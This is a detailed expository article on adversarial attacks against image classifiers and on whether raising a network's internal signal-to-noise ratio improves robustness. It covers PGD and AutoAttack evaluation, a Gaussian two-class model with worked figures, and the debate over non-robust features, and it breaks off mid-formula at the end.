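# Signal-to-noise ratio and adversarial robustness: whether strengthening relevant features and discarding irrelevant ones protects image classifiers

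## What the claim says and how robustness is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "panda" or "digital clock". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting their internal settings using a large collection of labelled images. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right class when someone slightly alters an image to cause an error. Ordinary training does not produce this ability. A network that correctly labels nearly every image in a test set can mislabel almost all of them after changes that a person would struggle to notice.

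Many proposed defences use an idea from signal processing. Engineers judge a radio link by its signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the wanted signal divided by the strength of the disturbance. In a classifier, the signal is whatever separates the classes in the numbers the network computes from an image, and the noise is whatever disturbs those numbers. The claim is that a higher ratio inside the network makes the classifier harder to fool. A designer can try to raise the ratio by strengthening features that matter for the task or discarding those that don't.

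### From pixels to a class

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three brightness values. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of image classifier in this literature, passes these values through a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple function to the results, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, form the layer's representation of the image. In a convolutional layer, the activations are grouped into channels, each of which maps where one kind of pattern occurs in the image. The last layer turns the final representation into one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which researchers report as the network's confidence.

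An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the classifier err. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a deep network misclassify an image. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, classified correctly. For every pixel value, they computed the gradient of the network's error, which shows whether a slight increase in that value would raise or lower the error. They then shifted every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the error, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file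 can record. The altered image looks the same to a human, but according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, the network rated the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered image a gibbon with 99.3%.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the fact that each layer of a network can enlarge a tiny change to the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper limit on how much each of eight layers in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, could enlarge the difference between two inputs. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 times. Because each layer acts on the output of the one before it, the limits multiply, giving a combined limit of roughly 790,000 times, though real perturbations may grow far less. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that small limits would rule out adversarial examples, but large limits do not prove that they exist.

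Measurements show that growth does occur. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared the activations for an original image x and an altered image x′ at each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the representation at layer l, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. The quantity is close to an inverted signal-to-noise ratio, though its denominator includes all the activity in the layer, not only the part that separates the classes. At the top layer, this ratio was much higher for adversarial images than for images with random noise.

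Liao and colleagues also trained a filter to clean the pixels before classification. Against their stronger attacks on the target network, the filter cut the average distance from the original image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without the filter. The remaining noise had grown as it passed through the network's layers, which they called the error amplification effect, so removing most of the noise from the pixels does not guarantee a correct classification.

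A classifier labels an image correctly when the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, is positive. A perturbation causes an error when it makes the margin negative. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with one channel from the middle of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, given a picture of a digital clock. On the clean picture, the channel responded mainly to meaningful content. On the perturbed picture, it was also active in irrelevant areas, and the network classified the picture as "space heater". In Xie, Wu and colleagues' account, such spurious activations can overwhelm those caused by the true signal.

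The step also has an exact version. Suppose that no class score can change by more than L times the largest change to any pixel value; L is then a Lipschitz constant of the network. A perturbation of size ε can lower the correct score by at most Lε and raise a rival by at most Lε. So the class cannot change as long as

ε ≤ margin / (2L)

which is the condition that *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states for changes of this kind. The margin plays the part of the signal and L limits how much noise a given perturbation can cause.

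By this reasoning, a network with stronger class evidence, or with less disturbance reaching its last layer, should withstand larger perturbations. Strengthening evidence and removing disturbance can fail in different ways. Strengthening evidence means multiplying some activations by more than others, which fails if the same activations also carry the disturbance, because both then grow. Removing disturbance means setting activations to zero or filtering them out, which fails if they also carried evidence.

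Much of the recent work concerns the second danger. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps to predict the class on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, report that earlier defences masked such features, and that later ones tried to repair them because they may still hold useful information. Their method rescales channels by different amounts and deletes none. Xie and colleagues, who built filters into the network to denoise its features, had similarly accepted that suppressing noise can also damage signal.

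### Why the same gain everywhere cannot help

The word "strengthening" invites a mistake. Let S be the amount by which the activations favour the correct class over its nearest rival, and let N be the most that an allowed perturbation can shift the balance towards the rival. The class survives if S is larger than N. Now multiply every activation by the same positive number g:

before the gain: the class survives if S > N

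after the gain: the class survives if gS > gN, that is, if S > N

Amplifying features can change a classifier's decision only if it affects the signal and the disturbance differently. If the evidence for the correct class is 3 and the disturbance against it is 4, the classifier gets the class wrong. Multiplying both by ten gives 30 and 40, so the classifier is still wrong. Halving only the disturbance gives 3 against 2, which is enough for the classifier to get the class right.

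A linear classifier shows the same thing in terms of pixels. It computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values and takes the class from its sign. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation that reverses the sign by moving every pixel value by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A shift in the same directions by more than half that amount is enough to cross the boundary. Doubling all the weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the attacker needs the same change as before. The margin condition behaves the same way, because scaling the scores multiplies the margin and L by the same factor.

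In a deep network, the cancellation is exact when the layers after the gain only take weighted sums and replace negative values with zero. Most layers also add constant offsets, and a gain changes the size of the weighted sums relative to these offsets. This change has no particular tendency to favour the signal, and scaling the offsets by the same factor removes it.

Scaling up all the final scores by the same factor changes only the network's confidence. Softmax turns larger score differences into a top probability closer to one, so that probability can rise from 80% to 99.9% without the network becoming any harder to fool.

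### Random noise and chosen perturbations

We have treated N as fixed so far, but its size depends on where the disturbance comes from. Take a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an opponent who can move each input by ε can use the sign of its weight to choose the harmful direction. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the sum shifts by εmn. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is then zero, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is only about εm√n.

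The chosen perturbation is thus √n times as effective as random noise of the same size. For the 32-by-32 colour images of the CIFAR-10 test collection, n is 3,072, so the factor is about 55. The factor grows with resolution, which is why a change too small to see can have a large effect on the output.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this result to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary between two classes does not curve too sharply, noise in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the class. By their analysis, an opponent restricted to a random 1% of the possible directions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length. A defence that blocks the other 99% may therefore still be vulnerable to perturbations too small to see.

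Experiments agree with the theory. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Tailored perturbations averaging 0.058 in size, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, caused errors on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused none, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

Adding random noise to training images does little to improve robustness either. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. The error rate was 86.2% after training with one kind of random noise and 90.4% with another. Including adversarial images in the training set lowered it to 17.9%.

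The signal-to-noise argument draws on engineering methods that mostly assume the noise does not depend on the receiver. Averaging many samples of static works because the averaging does not change the static. But an attacker who knows the network can compute gradients through any gain or filter the designer has added. If the designer doubles the weight of certain channels, pixel changes that move those channels have twice the effect, and the attack shifts towards them. The noise N therefore depends partly on the defence.

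A ratio measured on perturbations made for the undefended network can therefore be high without showing that the defended network is robust. When Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser to protect the class scores instead of the pixels, accuracy at the larger perturbation size rose from 14.4% to 69.2%. But they had made those test images without the denoiser in place, and they acknowledged in a footnote that such attacks are properly called "oblivious". The result shows that the denoiser can counter perturbations aimed at the classifier alone, but not how well the combined system would withstand perturbations aimed at it.

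### Budgets, attacks and scores

A robustness test must limit how much the attacker can change an image. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and the size of a change is measured by a norm. A robustness figure has no definite meaning without both. The most common norm in this field, the maximum norm or ℓ∞, takes the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall length of the change, so it allows a large alteration in a few places.

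Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the panda procedure in small steps. Each step moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the network's error, then resets any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. The single-step version is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

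Adversarial training uses the attack as a teacher. While the network learns, the training program attacks it continually and trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average over images of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

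In this formula, L is the network's error (no longer the Lipschitz constant), θ is its settings, x is an image, y is the correct class and δ is the perturbation. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the error, and the trainer chooses θ to minimize that maximum. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. It reduced their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on these images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

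Adversarial training also takes more computing time. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) puts the extra arithmetic at about nine times the usual amount, but still ranks adversarial training among the most effective defences. Many signal-to-noise methods are additions to it, so the fair comparison is with an adversarially trained network without the addition.

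The score depends heavily on the attack. At a budget of 8 pixel steps, the same adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, because each attack searched for perturbations more effectively than the last.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, created AutoAttack so that a defence's inventors would not choose the attacks used to test it. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different measures of error. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists the other two as FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and Square Attack, which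 tries changes and observes the classifier's scores without using gradients. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 49.12% accuracy against PGD-20 and 44.28% against AutoAttack.

The tests include a gradient-free attack because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker while successful perturbations still exist. The uniform gain from the earlier calculation can mask gradients by itself. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, a measure of error that flattens out as the network's confidence in the right class approaches one. If the gain makes the scores large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

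Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD had almost no effect. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any classification, the same attack began to find errors. A designer who amplifies activations can therefore raise a network's measured robustness without changing its real robustness. One of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack measures error with a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are scaled by a common factor.

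An adaptive attack goes further than any fixed set of attacks because the tester designs it with full knowledge of the defence being tested. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes the adaptive adversary as one aware of "whether and how" the defence is in use. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, not as the ultimate attack. Layers that keep only the strongest activations are among the defences discredited when other researchers examined how their gradients behaved.

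Robust accuracy measured by any of these tests is an upper bound on the true figure for the tested images and budget, because a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would have changed the class. A successful attack within the budget does prove that the classifier is not robust at that image. The margin condition guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size changes the class, but with a ceiling on growth like AlexNet's, that size would be far smaller than one pixel step.

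Reported robust accuracy has often been much too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than originally reported. For 13 of them the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack scores can also be too high, so RobustBench, a public ranking that covered more than 120 defences by 2022, lists beside each score the best known estimate of that defence's robust accuracy.

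## A two-class model in which the ratio can be computed exactly

Attacks on a trained network give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so statisticians have studied a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each of two classes is a cloud of points scattered around its own centre, and an attacker can move any point by a limited amount. In this model, the signal-to-noise ratio, the best attack and the true robust accuracy all have exact formulas. Whether a higher ratio brings more robustness depends on the norm used to measure how far the attacker moves a point.

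### Clean and robust accuracy

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x, a list of d numbers called features:

x = yμ + σz

The list μ gives each feature's average in class +1, and the averages in class −1 are −μ. The list z contains independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and σ sets the size of the random variation.

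A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x, so it is right when y(w·x) is positive. Putting in the formula for x gives

y(w·x) = w·μ + σy(w·z)

The first term is fixed. The second varies around zero with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. So

clean accuracy = Φ( w·μ / σ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. The quantity in the brackets is the signal-to-noise ratio in this model. The signal is the distance of a class centre from the midpoint, seen along the direction of the weights, and the noise is the natural variation of the data. The attacker's perturbation is not part of it.

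Now let the attacker add a perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The most this can take away from y(w·x) is ε‖w‖_q, where q is the dual of p, the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker again follows the signs of the weights, and the loss is ε‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best move is straight towards the boundary, and the loss is ε‖w‖₂. Either way the loss is the same for every input and comes off the signal:

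robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_q) / σ‖w‖₂ )

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) uses a more general version of this formula that also covers correlated features.

### The same ratio under two budgets

With an ℓ2 budget, ‖w‖₂ cancels in the second term and the robust accuracy becomes Φ( w·μ / σ‖w‖₂ − ε/σ ). The attack subtracts ε/σ from the ratio whatever the weights are, so the classifier with the highest ratio is also the most robust. Weights proportional to μ give the highest ratio, ‖μ‖₂/σ, and the best robust accuracy is

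Φ( (‖μ‖₂ − ε) / σ )

Here the signal-to-noise claim is simply true.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attack subtracts (ε/σ) × ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which does depend on the weights. The factor ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 for a classifier that uses a single feature and √d for one that gives d features equal weight. Adding features can therefore raise the signal-to-noise ratio while raising the amount the attack subtracts even faster.

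Take one strong feature with mean 2 and 10,000 weak features with mean 0.03, all with σ = 1, and let the attacker move each feature by up to 0.06. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a ratio of 2:

clean accuracy = Φ(2) = 97.7%

robust accuracy = Φ(2 − 0.06) = Φ(1.94) = 97.4%

A second classifier weights every feature by its mean, which gives the highest possible ratio:

w·μ = 2² + 10,000 × 0.03² = 4 + 9 = 13

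‖w‖₂ = √13 ≈ 3.606

‖w‖₁ = 2 + 10,000 × 0.03 = 302

clean accuracy = Φ(13 / 3.606) = Φ(3.606) = 99.98%

robust accuracy = Φ( (13 − 0.06 × 302) / 3.606 ) = Φ(−1.42) = 7.8%

The ratio has risen from 2 to 3.6, but robust accuracy has collapsed. The weak features contribute 9 of the 13 units of signal, and the attacker can remove 18 units through them. Random changes of the same size again mostly cancel out.

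| Change to the input | Strong feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.98% |
| Each feature moved by 0.06, direction random | 97.7% | 99.98% |
| Each feature moved by up to 0.06, direction chosen | 97.4% | 7.8% |
| Total ℓ2 length up to 1, direction chosen | 84.1% | 99.5% |

Under the ℓ2 budget in the last row, the ranking reverses, and using the weak features makes the classifier more robust. The two classifiers are equally robust at an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.019, and below that the one that uses all the features is more robust.

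### A ratio that includes the attacker

Dan and colleagues proposed a replacement for the ordinary ratio, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. Imagine that the attacker shifts the centre of each class towards the other by some list of amounts s within the budget, chosen to leave the centres as close together as possible. The adversarial ratio is the distance that remains between them, in units of the noise:

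adversarial ratio = 2 × the minimum over permitted s of ‖μ − s‖₂ / σ

The factor of 2 appears because statisticians measure from one centre to the other, while the ratio above uses the distance from a centre to the midpoint. The statisticians' distance also accounts for unequal or correlated noise in the features. The best robust accuracy any classifier can reach, linear or not, is Φ of half the adversarial ratio, which reduces to the ordinary ratio when ε = 0.

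In the worked example, the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. This is enough to erase every weak feature, whose signal is only 0.03, and to cut the strong one from 2 to 1.94. The adversarial ratio is therefore 3.88, compared with an ordinary ratio of 7.21 on the same scale. No classifier can exceed 97.4% accuracy under this attack, and discarding the 10,000 weak features is the right decision even though they are informative.

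With a budget of 0.01, the attacker can reduce the weak means only to 0.02, so the best classifier still uses them, giving them weights of 0.02 beside a weight of 1.99 for the strong feature. These weights come from soft-thresholding, which lowers every mean by ε and sets to zero any that would become negative. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found that this rule gives the best linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget. In this model, soft-thresholding is therefore an exact version of "strengthen what is relevant and discard what isn't", and a feature's relevance depends on the attacker's budget as well as on the task.

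Dan and colleagues give a more extreme example. They compare two problems in which each class centre is 6 noise units from the midpoint. The first puts all the signal in a single feature, and the second spreads it evenly over d features. If the attacker can move each feature by 6/√d, the best robust error in the first problem falls below one in ten million as d grows. In the second problem it is exactly one half, which is no better than ignoring the input.

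The adversarial ratio also governs how well a classifier can learn from limited data. If r is the ratio and n the number of training examples, the gap between a learned classifier's robust error and the best possible one is, apart from lower-order factors, of the order

e^(−r²/8) × d/n

Dan and colleagues proved that no learning method can do essentially better than this rate in the worst case, and built a method that achieves it. In the worked example, the drop in the ratio from 7.21 to 3.88 makes the gap about a hundred times as large for the same number of examples. Their method estimates the means and the noise, then subtracts the attacker's best shift before setting the weights. The simpler method of weighting features by their estimated means generally leaves a gap however much data is used, because it converges on the classifier that is best without an attacker.

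For ℓ2 budgets, Dobriban and colleagues showed that the optimal robust classifier is the ordinary optimal classifier for a weaker signal, with μ multiplied by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂. If the two classes are equally common, shrinking μ does not move the boundary, so the same classifier is best on both clean and attacked data. If one class is rarer, the boundary moves further toward that class, and no classifier is best on both.

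In their example, a rare class makes up 20% of the data, with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. By their formulas, the classifier that is best on clean data has 88.8% accuracy on clean data and 79.2% under attack, slightly below the 80% from always guessing the common class. The classifier that is best under attack has 86.3% accuracy on clean data and 81.4% under attack. With three classes in a row, the most robust classifier can ignore the middle class entirely, because the attacker can push every point out of a region narrower than 2ε.

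### How much signal robustness needs

Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, asked how high the ordinary ratio must be before any robust linear classifier exists. They based the perturbation budget ε on the natural noise in the data, which has a typical ℓ2 length of σ√d across d features. A perturbation shorter than this is generally hard to tell from noise, so they argued that a useful defence must withstand an ε equal to some fixed fraction of σ√d.

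The ℓ2 formula implies that good clean accuracy needs a ratio of 2 or 3, however many features there are. Good robust accuracy needs ‖μ‖₂/σ to exceed ε/σ by 2 or 3, so the ratio has to grow like √d. With 361 features and a fraction of 0.3, ε is 5.7σ, and a robust accuracy of 97.7% requires a ratio of 7.7. In simulations with 361 features, Shi and Ding trained support vector machines, a standard linear classifier, on 4,000 points at a time. These classifiers did well on clean data once the ratio passed 2 but became robust only at much higher ratios.

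Their theorem extends this to other norms, again with budgets as large as typical noise. The ratio must be at least of the order of

- √d for ℓp budgets with p between 1 and 2
- d^(1/p) for finite p above 2
- √(log d) for ℓ∞

The mild ℓ∞ requirement comes from setting ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ to 1 in the proof, which is true only of a classifier that uses one feature. If the signal is spread evenly, the requirement is √d times higher. All these minimums also depend on the attacker's budget. A ratio of 2 was enough in the worked example because the budget was only 0.06, whereas the largest random deviation among 10,001 features is typically about 4.

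Shi and Ding themselves doubted that a classifier should resist every perturbation of that size. They displayed their data as 19-by-19 images in which only the central cell carries the class, white for one and black for the other. A perturbation within the budget can turn that cell from white to black, but a person would then change their answer too. They proposed a stricter definition of an adversarial example that separately limits movement along the signal direction. Under this definition, a moderate ratio is enough for robustness in any number of dimensions, but only if the weights point almost exactly along μ, with an angular error that shrinks faster than 1/√d.

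Ordinary training did not achieve such precision. Keeping a trained machine's ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero brought its error under the new definition close to the optimum. The same pruning failed when the same signal was spread equally over all 361 features, which amounts to rotating the coordinates. Discarding features helped only when few of them carried the signal.

### When part of the noise is signal

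In the worked example, the attacker moves the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which is exactly their average in the other class. The perturbation, so far counted as disturbance, therefore adds real evidence for the wrong answer. A classifier that responds to that evidence is using the same kind that gave it 99.98% accuracy on clean data.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a model in which the first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak features has a small mean η in the direction of the label, and the attacker can move each feature by 2η.

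When an input of class +1 has a correct first feature, the attack leaves that feature at +1 but makes the weak features typical of class −1. The result looks exactly like a clean input of class −1 with a misleading first feature, so a classifier that gets the attacked inputs right must get those clean ones wrong. The first feature is correct in 95% of cases and misleading in 5%, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Using the first feature alone gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data or a bigger network cannot remove the limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

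Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while robust training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, without any adversarial images. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This directly supports discarding weak features, though in a single-layer classifier.

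The trade-off also appears in deep networks, including the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. Tsipras and colleagues observed that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training examples, particularly on MNIST, but begins to reduce it as the training set grows. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and fitted a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. On that curve, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the required ℓ∞ perturbation by about two thirds. One suggested reason is that a network must be sensitive to small details to tell similar dog breeds apart, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

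### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real image collections contain a lot of such evidence. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the same average after the attacker has changed each image to make y·f(x) as low as it can. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is not positive.

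The worked example shows that a feature's ordinary usefulness can be a poor guide to its usefulness under attack. The strong feature scores 0.89 without an attack and 0.87 under attack. The sum of the 10,000 weak features, scaled in the same way, scores 0.95 without an attack, so ordinary training should favor it, but its score falls to −0.95 under attack.

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

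1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class for it, say "cat", either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on the stored images alone and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified the unaltered test images with good accuracy. It should have learned nothing useful about real cats if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, so they must have added patterns that also occur in real cat pictures. This would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data.

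A companion experiment removed non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two images almost identically in its second-to-last layer. An ordinary network trained on the adjusted images had good accuracy on both clean and adversarial test images. When they used an ordinary network to guide the adjustments instead, the newly trained network still had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Filtering the data can therefore produce robustness, but the filtering in this experiment relied on an adversarially trained network.

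Several replies appeared that August. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool a network but contain no pattern that generalises, so a network trained on them learns nothing transferable. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this. They claim that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, and there may be others.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to them. The true share could be higher, so it is still unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from non-robust features. His finding weakens the original result but does not overturn it.

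The definition of a useful, non-robust feature poses another difficulty, which Goh (2019) also examined in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Adding a large amount of fragile, meaningless variation to a robust feature gives a sum that is useful because of the robust feature and fragile because of the variation. The sum meets the definition even though it contains no fragile evidence. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but replied that such features could not have taught the new network to classify real images.

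Non-robust features may also be less alien to people than the original paper implied. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, accepts that these features are not just a product of overfitting. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, the labels a computer had given to most of the adversarial images they saw.

The question was still open in 2025 and 2026. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) places the trade-off in a wider setting. It argues that optimizing accuracy on a fixed data distribution rewards the use of every correlation, including those that break when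 conditions change, and proposes relying on features that cause the label. This argument concerns changes of environment, which are a different threat from an attacker who can alter pixels within a set limit.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) leave the pixels that matter most for the class unperturbed during adversarial training, so that the network can still learn non-robust features there. A person can mark these pixels, or a program can select the smallest set that accounts for half of a trained network's gradient. An earlier method, PART, instead reduces the perturbation on unimportant pixels.

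They tested their networks with AutoAttack at four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and reported that clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy held steady or improved. The gains were largest at the small budgets. This may be because, as in the Gaussian model, weak features help the classifier when the budget is below their means and hurt it when the budget is above them.

### What a linear model leaves out

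The formulas assume that the attacker can change each feature directly, by up to the same amount. In a network, the attacker changes pixels, and the layers in between determine how far each feature moves. A small pixel change may greatly shift a feature with a large mean, so the mean alone does not show whether to keep the feature. Training a network also changes the features, whereas in the two-class model only the weights can change.

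A linear classifier also has the same gradient at every input, so the best attack has a formula, and gradient masking, which can occur in deep networks, is impossible.

Dobriban and colleagues proved that no deep network can beat a linear classifier on their two-class problem, but the result depends on the classes being bell-shaped with equal spread. Photographs of cats and dogs are not distributed this way. Tsipras and colleagues likewise based their theorem on a problem where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, and they acknowledged that human vision may be a counterexample for real images. They noted that even if such a classifier exists for real images, trained networks might still rely on fragile features and lose accuracy when robust training removes them.

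Because μ and σ are known in the model, researchers can compute which features to keep at a given ε, but in a trained network they have to estimate the signal and the noise from activations.

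## Measuring signal and noise in trained classifiers

Robustness researchers use three signal-to-noise ratios for trained networks. They compute these ratios from the network's scores, its activations or the image itself, with a different definition of signal and noise for each.

| Measure | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-to-signal penalty | Score of the correct class | Largest change in that score within the budget, by a linear approximation |
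| Relative feature deviation | Overall size of the features | Distance that an attack moves the features |
| Spectral signal-to-noise ratio | Energy of the image at one spatial frequency | Energy of the perturbation at the same frequency |

All three signals are stand-ins for the evidence that separates the classes. A feature can be large, or an image can have a lot of energy at some frequency, without helping to tell a cat from a dog. Comparing existing networks shows only whether a ratio predicts robustness. To find out whether raising the ratio helps, researchers have to change it deliberately and attack the resulting network.

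### A training penalty on the noise-to-signal ratio

Ma and Liang (2020), in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification*, made the signal-to-noise ratio part of training. Their networks classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, but the derivation also applies to image classifiers that alternate between computing weighted sums and replacing negative values with zero.

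For any given input, some units in such a network output zero and the rest pass their value on. While this pattern of "off" and "on" units stays the same, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per class. The score of the correct class is then

z = w·x + b

This equation is exact, but w and b change from one input to another. The list w is the gradient of the score. If a perturbation δ leaves the pattern unchanged, the score becomes z + w·δ. Dividing the change by the score gives the noise-to-signal ratio, and with an ℓ∞ budget of ε it has a ceiling:

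|w·δ| / |z| ≤ ‖w‖₁ε / |z|

The ceiling comes from the same step that gave the attacker's ε‖w‖₁ in the two-class model, and the same perturbation reaches it.

A network with two inputs and two units shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

z = h₁ − 3h₂

At x = (0.6, 0.4), the first unit outputs 0.8 and the second is off. Near this input, z = 2x₁ − x₂, so w = (2, −1) and ‖w‖₁ = 3. For ε = 0.05, the ratio is at most 3 × 0.05 / 0.8 ≈ 0.19. The worst perturbation changes the input to (0.55, 0.45) and lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.65, which matches the formula.

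With ε = 0.2, the formula gives a ratio of 0.75, which would leave a score of 0.2. The true score at (0.4, 0.6) is −0.4, because the second unit, which the approximation leaves out, switches on as soon as x₂ exceeds x₁. In a deep network, thousands of units may switch within the perturbation budget, so a low ratio does not guarantee robustness.

The ratio also leaves out the other classes, and a perturbation can raise another class's score while barely changing the correct one. Even where the approximation holds, the label is safe only if ε‖w − wᵢ‖₁ is smaller than z − zᵢ for every other class i, where zᵢ and wᵢ are that class's score and weights. As with the margin condition, a uniform gain leaves the ratio unchanged.

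For a training example that the network already classifies correctly, Ma and Liang minimise

(z − 1)² + Σ zᵢ² + Σ max(0, 1 − z + zᵢ) + β log(1 + ‖w‖₁ε / |z|)

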